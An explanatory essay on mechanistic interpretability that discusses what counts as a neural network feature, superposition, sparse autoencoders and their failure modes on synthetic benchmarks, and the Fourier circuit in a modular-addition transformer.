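# Why the correct features of a neural network are hard to identify outside toy settings

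## What counts as a feature, and three meanings of correct

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design a network's architecture and training process, but training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Researchers therefore work backwards from the finished network. Most of their explanations describe *features*, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this image contains a curve", that the network represents internally and uses to compute its output. These explanations depend on a list of features. For a network trained on real text or images, no such list exists beforehand, different methods produce different lists, and researchers disagree about what would make a list correct.

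A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them in weighted sums, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. We can picture an activation of a thousand numbers as a point in a space with a thousand axes, one per neuron. A direction in that space may run along an axis or between axes.

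Most language models are transformers. Their attention layers move information between words, their MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process it at each word, and both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to compensate without changing what the network computes. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Researchers have long asked whether they do, and reopened the question in 2026.

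### Why researchers gave up neurons

Researchers first looked for features in image networks one neuron at a time and often found them, such as neurons that responded to curves. Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to unrelated things. The best-known one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability. An automated survey at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

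Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered the explanation that much of the field adopted. Suppose each feature has a direction $w_i$ of its own, and an activation $a$ is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the strength $x_i$ of its feature:

$$a \approx x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

This supposition is called the linear representation hypothesis. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. A layer can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them are present at once. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others.

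*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to compute by hand. Two features share a single neuron, which takes the value +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. Two ReLU readers, one for each sign, recover both features correctly unless both are present, because the features then cancel and the neuron's value is 0. If each feature independently occurs in 5% of inputs, both are present in one input out of 400, and the readers recover about 95% of each feature's variance. A linear reader recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

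When features outnumber neurons, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable. Shi and colleagues also show that neurons can be polysemantic when features don't outnumber them. For example, if two neurons represent two features along perpendicular directions tilted 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. A neuron that fires for cats and cars is therefore weak evidence for superposition, though it does suggest looking for directions instead of individual neurons.

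The standard instrument for that search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It has a dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, usually many more than the layer has neurons. For each activation $a$ it computes a strength $z_j$ for every entry and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat a = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

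Each entry is a latent, active when $z_j$ is above zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions, which usually have a fixed length of one, so as to make the following quantity small on average over many inputs:

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest latents. In either case, the objective depends only on the activations of one layer, not on what later layers do with them.

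### The return to neurons

Several groups have since returned to studying neurons, the units built into the architecture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Cammarata attributes the incoherent late layers of InceptionV1, the image network that provided much of the early evidence, to flaws in its architecture. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

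*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports measurements on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers at each step raised its loss (average prediction error) by only 2.9%. A judge model given a short written description of a neuron could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

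These results weaken the case for abandoning neurons, though they do not show that every neuron is a feature. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Within each family of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per word fragment as the smallest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition-type compression occurs in the residual stream, where many features share limited room, but that little of it occurs in the MLP neurons. If that is right, researchers would still have to decompose the residual stream even if they had a list of neurons they could interpret.

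Whether a unit has "one job" also depends on how jobs are counted. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model's output towards the name "John" both when asked about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when asked about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two meanings if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria in current use for a unit's having a single meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another. Cammarata points out that his 90% figure depends on such a choice.

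### Definitions of a feature

Correct features are hard to identify partly because researchers use the word "feature" for different things. When asked to define it, many describe a computational primitive, which is a variable in the algorithm that the network runs. Recovering these primitives would be like decompiling a program to recover its variables. This definition is the most demanding one. A network may not implement any single clean algorithm, and the convincing examples of recovered primitives come from small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition.

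In practice, researchers use "feature" more loosely, to mean a salient property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate with a sensible effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature in this sense as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. According to the review, a structure that meets this definition may be only one of several representations of the concept in the same network.

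Much theoretical work assumes that features exist, so it needs neither definition. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the experimenter generates the features and feeds them to the network, so what they are is already known. Results about these features carry over to a language model only if it contains features of the same kind.

Another confusion is that "feature" can mean either some part of a network's internals or the external condition that this part stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes these as the vehicle and content senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes are all called features. It is safer to use "feature" for the property, "direction" for the vector thought to carry it, and "latent" for an entry in an SAE's dictionary, since a latent may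 not correspond to any feature.

Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature. They rejected "any function of the input" because it would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", which does not look like a feature in the way that "cat" and "car" do. They also objected to restricting the term to properties that people understand, since a network for predicting protein structure might use a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. They tentatively settled on properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

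They concede that this is slightly circular. To apply the definition, one has to recognise that a neuron in a larger network represents a single property, but the definition was meant to explain what counts as a single property. It is also unclear how large "sufficiently large" is. Cammarata trained image networks over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small one has a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has neurons for particular kinds. Whether "car" is a feature would then depend on the size of the network.

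### Red and blue, eggs and cubes

An invented example shows how much freedom remains in choosing features even when we can observe the layer directly. An image network has to name four types of object: red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes. Researchers have twenty images to study it with. In one layer, the activation has a colour coordinate $c$, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a shape coordinate $s$, which is +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The activation also weakly represents minor properties, such as a furry surface. Ignoring those, the four types sit at the corners of a square.

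The natural description has two features, colour and shape. But we could equally well say that the layer represents four object types, one per corner, or that it holds twenty stored images. The next layer may not show which description is right. Suppose it scores the answer "red cube" by computing $c + s$, which gives 2 for a red cube, 0 for a red egg or a blue cube, and −2 for a blue egg. That sum combines two properties, but it also measures how far the activation points towards the red-cube corner, so the same weights fit both descriptions. If another part of the network used $c$ alone, say to report the colour, the description in terms of properties would become the shorter one, because describing each fact about colour in terms of object types would take two types.

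An SAE's training objective, by contrast, does favour one set of features over another. Suppose the SAE has four dictionary entries of length one. It can use them for red, blue, egg and cube, with two latents active on each image at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it can use them for the four corners, with one latent active at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the corners perfectly, so the objective favours the object types, whether or not later layers read colour and shape separately. With twenty entries, the SAE can do even better on this objective by giving each image its own latent and reproducing the minor properties exactly.

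Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary entries would cover these properties, but a wide dictionary may instead learn the nine combinations. The gap between the two counts widens as the number of combinations grows.

Each of the three descriptions has a use. Colour and shape help predict what the network will do with a combination it has not seen, provided it treats the two separately. The four object types are useful for testing. Software engineers divide a program's possible inputs into classes that should behave alike and test each class. Similarly, a researcher who has confirmed that the network's internals behave similarly within each object type can examine robustness in four cases instead of image by image. The twenty stored images don't help predict what the network will do with a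 twenty-first, but checking every input is a complete verification when there are few possible inputs. Single items are also the right level of detail when a network has memorised its facts, such as celebrities' birthdays.

### Three standards of correctness

"The correct features" can mean three different things: the factors in the process that generated the data, the variables the network computes with, or the properties that help a person do something, such as monitor or correct the network. All three are the same in a well-behaved toy setting, but in general they can differ.

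*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites image classifiers that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A method that reported a fish feature would be right about the data, which contain fish, but would miss the network's partial reliance on fingers. Someone checking whether the classifier will work underwater needs to know about the fingers, while someone sorting holiday photographs might need only the fish feature.

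Activations can also contain structure that comes from the data and that the network never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical network that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as independent, although every pair in the data falls on a complicated curve. Because activations are transformed inputs, the curve will show up in them too. An analyst who finds it has discovered something true about the data, but the curve plays no part in the network's computation.

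The same post gives a second, opposite case. A layer of ten neurons learns to approximate $x^2$ by adding up ten bent lines, each of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$. The output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional space, the one along which the bent lines add up to $x^2$. Nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others, so an SAE will probably miss it. In a network this small, an analyst can find the direction by looking at the output weights. The post then scales the case up to 80,000 such functions sharing 40,000 neurons. Each function's subspace then overlaps with others, and the directions that matter are no longer obvious. Many of the directions an SAE returned there might still look meaningful, since they would cluster around particular subtasks.

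Usefulness to a person is another, separate meaning of "correct". Smith gives the example of a program's loop counter. If a network keeps such a counter, the counter is a variable of the network's computation, but it matches nothing in the input or output, and someone who inspected the texts on which it fires would struggle to interpret it. Conversely, a latent that reliably detects an unwanted behaviour is useful in a monitor even if the network computes with finer or coarser variables.

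Each standard requires different evidence. Comparing features with the factors that generated the data requires a list of those factors, which exists when an experimenter wrote the data. Testing a claim about the network's variables requires intervening on the network and examining what later layers read. Testing a claim of usefulness requires a task and a competing method to outperform. Shi and colleagues grade claims on a finer scale of six levels: whether information is present in an activation, whether a given kind of reader can access it, whether its direction has been identified, whether a reconstruction can replace the activation, whether the network uses the information causally, and whether an account of it predicts the results of new interventions. They stress that evidence for one level is not automatically evidence for another. A researcher may read a feature's value accurately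 without having found the direction the network assigned to it, and may find that direction without knowing how the network uses it.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Much work with large dictionaries has proceeded as if the three standards would converge, so that a big enough catalogue would list simple properties of the world that the network computes with and a person can read. Smith, then working on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls this the strong feature hypothesis and criticizes the assumptions behind it. The weak linear representation hypothesis, which he considers well supported, holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions. The strong version holds that all or nearly all of them are. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can grasp in isolation. Together, the strong version and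 monosemanticity imply that a complete catalogue of features completely describes the network. One AI safety proposal, to list all the features and check whether any is dangerous, depends on that implication.

Smith doubts both parts. It is not obvious that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler or less simple than "dog". Nor does everything a system can do require an explicit representation, a point Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates with AlphaZero, a chess program. If AlphaZero chooses one move over another because a search two hundred moves deep rated it higher, the reason for the choice may not be stored anywhere in the system. Even if a network does recognise Arabic by means of an Arabic feature, learning this tells us something about the network's format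 but leaves open the main question of how the network computes that feature.

The best reply draws on an argument by Elhage and colleagues. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. A feature stored in another format takes further layers to decode, which is wasteful. This applies to a loop counter as much as to "dog", so a defender of the strong linear hypothesis can give up monosemanticity without giving up the hypothesis. Apparent exceptions can often be redescribed as linear representations of more exotic features.

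Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This makes the claim of linearity hard to refute, because a defender can choose the features afterwards. The argument from arithmetic gives a reason to expect that later layers read along directions. But it doesn't establish two other things the catalogue needs, that an activation is a sum of entries from one fixed list and that the directions read are the ones that let activations be reconstructed from few entries. In the $x^2$ network, the output weights specify the reading direction, and an SAE trained on the activations has no access to those weights.

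## Synthetic data: networks whose features are written in advance

The simplest way to get a list of correct features is to write it before generating the data. An experimenter decides how many features there are, gives each a direction or a rule, sets how often and how strongly it occurs, and generates data accordingly. Unlike with a language model, the experimenter can then compare the features a method returns with the original list, and can change one property at a time, such as how often two features occur together, to see which methods start to fail.

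### Toy models of superposition

Elhage and colleagues took this route in 2022. Their input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each $x_i$ is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller hidden layer of $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

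Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden layer. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. The results are easy to read off the weights. If $W_i$ has a length near zero, the network has dropped feature $i$. If $W_i$ points partly along other columns, the feature shares its direction with theirs.

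Without the ReLU, a network with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions always keeps the 5 most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as most features are present most of the time. As the features become sparser, it stores more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important features. A smaller network, with 5 features and 2 hidden dimensions, stores two features at right angles when the features are dense. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

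The arithmetic of the pentagon explains why sparsity matters. Suppose the five directions have length one and only the first feature is present, at strength 1. Projecting onto the five directions gives 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false values on the neighbours. That leaves 0.69 for the first feature, which slightly longer columns can restore to 1. The scheme fails when two features that are not neighbours are both present at full strength. Each then gets only 0.19, which the bias and ReLU reduce to zero, while the absent feature between them gets 0.62 and so still appears in the output. At 80% sparsity, about 26% of inputs contain two or more of the five features. At 90% the share falls to 8%, and the occasional error adds less to the loss than leaving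 a feature out would.

The experimenter put five features in the data every time, but the network stored two, four or five of them depending on how often they occurred. A method that reported five features in the network that stored two would overcount that network's features, even though the data contained five.

Researchers still use this model to check newer methods, including gradient kernels and methods that split up a network's weights, against a known answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits up weights, takes the correct answer to be one component per feature, each a matrix that keeps that feature's column of $W$ and is zero elsewhere. The justification is that the network uses a column only when its feature is present, so removing the columns of absent features barely changes the output. Even in this model, deriving the mechanisms from the known features requires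 an argument about how the network works.

### Features at several levels

The toy model's features are all of one kind, but real data have parts within parts. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a synthetic task with this structure, the Random Hierarchy Model. A class label produces a short group of high-level features, as a picture might consist of a background, a face and a body. Each of those produces a group of lower-level features, as a face consists of eyes, a mouth and so on, and this repeats until the lowest-level features form the input. Each label or feature can produce any of $m$ interchangeable groups, which the paper calls synonyms. No group can come from two different parents, so anyone who has the rules can work upwards from an input and name every feature at every level.

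A network trained on this task is given only inputs and labels. To find out which features its layers represent, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped groups of low-level features for their synonyms and measured how far each layer's activations moved, relative to the distance between its activations on two random inputs. In a trained deep network, swaps at the lowest level barely changed the activations of the second layer or any later one. Swaps at the next level up barely changed those of the third layer or any later one, and so on up the hierarchy. Each layer had merged the synonyms of one more level and represented only the higher-level feature they encode.

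The network needs surprisingly little data to do this, roughly $n_c m^L$ examples for $n_c$ classes, $m$ synonyms per feature and $L$ levels. With 8 classes, 8 synonyms, 3 levels and groups of two, that is about 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible inputs. Within any class, synonyms occur as often as each other, so the network can identify them by their frequencies. It takes about $n_c m^L$ examples to distinguish this pattern from chance. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between low-level features and labels, deep networks did little better than guessing in most settings, even after training on over 90% of the possible inputs.

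The written list of features is complete and correct here, but no single layer holds all of it. Searching a late layer for the exact low-level groups in the input should fail, because the network has discarded them. The swapping test also shows only which distinctions a layer ignores, not which directions carry the distinctions it keeps.

### How a wrong sparsity setting gives wrong features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to find directions, and whoever trains one must choose its L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Using synthetic data, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a wrong L0 changes the features the SAE learns. Many papers instead treat L0 as a free choice between sparser descriptions and better reconstruction.

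Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest test has five features at right angles in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average, and the first feature tends to occur together with each of the others. An SAE with L0 set to 2 learned all five directions exactly. The researchers then started another SAE at this correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8, and it moved away from the solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature's direction. When the first feature was instead made less likely to occur with the others, this component was negative. Superposition cannot be the cause, because the features are at right angles.

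This happens because one feature's presence helps to predict another's. Suppose the first feature occurs in 60% of the inputs that contain the second and in 27% of those that do not, always at strength 1. If L0 is so low that the first feature's own latent cannot fire, the best guess of its strength is 0.60 when the second feature is present and 0.27 when it is absent. The SAE's constant term can supply 0.27, and the second feature's latent can add the remaining 0.33 by tilting towards the first feature's direction. This lowers the average error but makes the latent's direction a mixture of the two features.

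A larger test had 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 at 11, the SAE learned them all. With L0 at 18, many latents were still correct. With L0 at 5, every latent mixed features together, yet this SAE had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, some small change to the correct dictionary always reduces the error, so training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

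Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the similarity between latents as a guide, because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In the toy models, the average similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point also did best at sparse probing, a test of how well a handful of latents can classify labelled text. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that the similarity curve can be almost flat over a wide range, so it is better for ruling out very low settings than for finding an exact one.

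### A benchmark with 16,384 written features

A language model must represent far more than fifty features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scaled the approach up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They generate the activations directly, without training a network. For each sample, they select candidate features by a correlated random draw, then remove any whose parent in a hierarchy is absent. For example, "golden retriever" could occur only together with "dog". The hierarchy covers 10,880 features in 128 trees, and at most one child of any parent can be present at a time. The activation is the sum of the remaining features' directions, each weighted by a random strength, plus a constant. The most common features occur in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%, with 34 present on average. Because there are more features than dimensions, the directions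 have to overlap, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour (0 would mean a right angle and 1 the same direction).

An SAE trained on these activations receives three main scores. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. The direction match is the average similarity between latents and true features, with each latent paired with a different feature. The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its closest feature. False alarms and misses both lower it, and a perfect score is 1.

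Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents:

- The standard type, which penalises the total strength of its latents, did poorly on all three scores in a variant of the benchmark with a deeper hierarchy. It had the best direction match of all when feature strengths varied widely.
- BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of samples, came in the middle on all three.
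- JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, scored about the same as BatchTopK.
- Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on, had the best direction match and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88. Their reconstruction was poor.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and did poorly on the other two scores.

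For comparison, simple probes trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information in an easily readable form, but the SAEs failed to isolate it.

Matching Pursuit picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. To find out why this reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap grew, the other four types reconstructed worse, as expected, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed better, even though its direction match and F1 fell. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between features to fit leftover parts of the activation with latents that correspond to no feature on the list.

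More elaborate ways of computing latent strengths sometimes help. In synthetic tests with 3,072 to 12,288 true directions, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that solving for the strengths separately on each sample recovered them better, provided the dictionary was fixed. The harm may come from learning the dictionary at the same time, because flexible strengths can then compensate for wrong directions.

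The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they could not have recovered every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the narrow width on purpose because they assumed that SAEs for language models are also narrower than the true number of features. But SAEs can miss most features even when they have one latent for each. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

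### Whether standard benchmarks rank a perfect SAE first

Researchers cannot compute a direction match for a language model, so they rely on indirect tests, of which SAEBench is the standard collection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the synthetic features to check how reliable these tests are. He trained 35 SAEs of the five types at different values of L0 and added a perfect one, whose dictionary consists of the 4,096 most common true directions and whose latents take exactly the right strengths. He also added degraded controls, such as SAEs with random weights and one whose dictionary he shuffled so that each latent was paired with the wrong direction. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first, the degraded ones last and the rest roughly in order of quality.

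Chanin could check three of SAEBench's tests in this way. The first is sparse probing, described above. The second, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong attribute, such as gender instead of profession, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for that attribute are switched off. The third, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off the latents for one category damages the classifier for that category without damaging those for related categories. Two other tests can only be run on SAEs for real language models, because synthetic features have no meaning. Automated interpretability tests whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires, and RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Chanin also ran all five tests on one SAE for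 Gemma-2-2B and on degraded copies of it.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with direction match, 35 synthetic SAEs | Score of intact Gemma SAE | Score with shuffled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | +0.49 to +0.87, depending on the task | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Spurious correlation removal | +0.65 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | not testable | 0.790 | 0.790 |
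| RAVEL | not testable | 0.697 | 0.290 |

None of the three tests that Chanin could check on synthetic data passed in full. Sparse probing tracked the true quality of the trained SAEs best, but it could not detect the shuffled dictionary because it uses only when latents fire, not their directions. Its scores also bunched near the maximum, with nearly every trained SAE above 0.99 on single features even though their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious correlation removal did detect the shuffling, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The perfect SAE had features for all the attributes in that test, so missing features are unlikely to explain its low score. When Chanin switched off 500 latents instead of the usual 10, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no relation to quality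 at the test's usual setting. Chanin advises researchers to stop using the last two tests.

Small differences between SAEs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants on Gemma-2-2B, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and 4 of those 7 measure reconstruction, which Matching Pursuit does very well without finding the true features.

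### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum test. SAEs assume that activations are sums of feature directions, and the synthetic data is built that way. A method that fails on this data, they argue, is unlikely to work on a language model. They add that any failure must be due to the SAEs and their training, since the usual explanation, that real features may not be directions, doesn't apply.

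The second point holds for the synthetic data, though it leaves open whether real features are directions. The first assumes that the synthetic problem is easier than the real one in every respect, which may not be true. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own calculation, their features overlap more than trillions of features would in a modern large model. The ranking of methods also depends on how the data is generated. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to favor general features over specific ones, did best on *SynthSAEBench*, where the features form a hierarchy. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, which had no hierarchy, Matryoshka SAEs recovered 0.03% of the directions when all features were equally common, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%.

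The right settings for the generator are also unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchy goes, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. In most of the variations they tried on their own benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs did best on true features and Matching Pursuit SAEs did best on reconstruction. The results of Chanin's audit of the benchmarks varied more with the settings. The correlation between scores for spurious correlation removal and true quality was +0.90 when he made feature strengths more variable and −0.10 when he made features more frequent, although each of these variants had only five trained SAEs.

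The benchmark also generates its activations without a network. Every feature on the list goes into the activations, whereas a trained network may drop some, as the toy model does, or discard them layer by layer, as in the Random Hierarchy Model. And because no later layer uses the activations, no description of them is more useful for computation than another. A high score therefore shows that a method can recover the factors that generated the data, but it is little evidence of whether the method would find the variables that a network computes with.

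The best argument for the benchmark is that it reproduces what researchers had already seen in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five such effects. Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench. SAEs are worse detectors than supervised probes. Raising L0 makes latents miss fewer occurrences of a feature but produce more false alarms. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well. A generator with nothing in common with a language model would be unlikely to reproduce all five.

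Still, some of these effects are stronger evidence than others. Supervised probes would beat SAEs on almost any data from which SAEs recover features imperfectly, so that match is weak evidence about the generator. The contrasting results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs are stronger evidence, because the Matryoshka result can reverse on a generator without a hierarchy. All five effects were known before the benchmark appeared, and a prediction made in advance would be better evidence. The work on L0 comes closest to this, since a pattern found in toy models led to a setting that also worked well on Gemma and Llama. But that success was measured by sparse probing, which researchers have been able to check against true features only in synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a more direct test in which researchers build generators on rival assumptions about what features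 are and see which one makes SAEs train as they do on a real model.

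## Algorithmic tasks and board games: known rules, features still to be found

Researchers can also test methods against known answers by training a small network on a task with fully known rules. Unlike generated activations, such a network performs a computation that researchers can try to explain. They know the right answer for every possible input and can examine every weight. But the rules don't specify how the network reaches those answers. It learns that during training, so researchers still have to find the features.

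### Modular addition

The most closely studied task of this kind is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The model receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and assigns a score, or logit, to each of the 113 possible answers $c$. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

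The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. A network that has grokked must contain some general method for adding.

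The method turned out to be trigonometry. The network places the numbers around a circle and represents $a$ by two coordinates, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is a frequency: it sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. These sines and cosines are the network's Fourier features. If $\alpha$ stands for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, the middle of the network combines these features according to the identities

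$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and the output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

For example, 10 + 3 can be computed on a twelve-hour clock with $k=1$, where each hour is 30 degrees. 10 sits at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 sits at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and the opposite answer, 7, scores −1.

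With 113 numbers, a single frequency does not clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At $k=14$, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these from the output, the loss rose sharply, and when they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%. The input weights also carried a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used, so a method based only on those weights would have listed one feature too many.

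Sharkey and colleagues cite this network as an example of people and networks solving the same problem differently, and point out that researchers understood its strategy only in retrospect. Researchers had not first derived sines and cosines from the rules of addition and then looked for them in the network.

### Different frequencies from different seeds

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the first only in their random seed. One used the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31; another used 40, 44 and 53; a third used 31, 45, 49 and 52; and the fourth used 17, 32, 42 and 51. Together, the five networks used 17 of the 56 distinct frequencies, and no frequency appeared in more than two networks.

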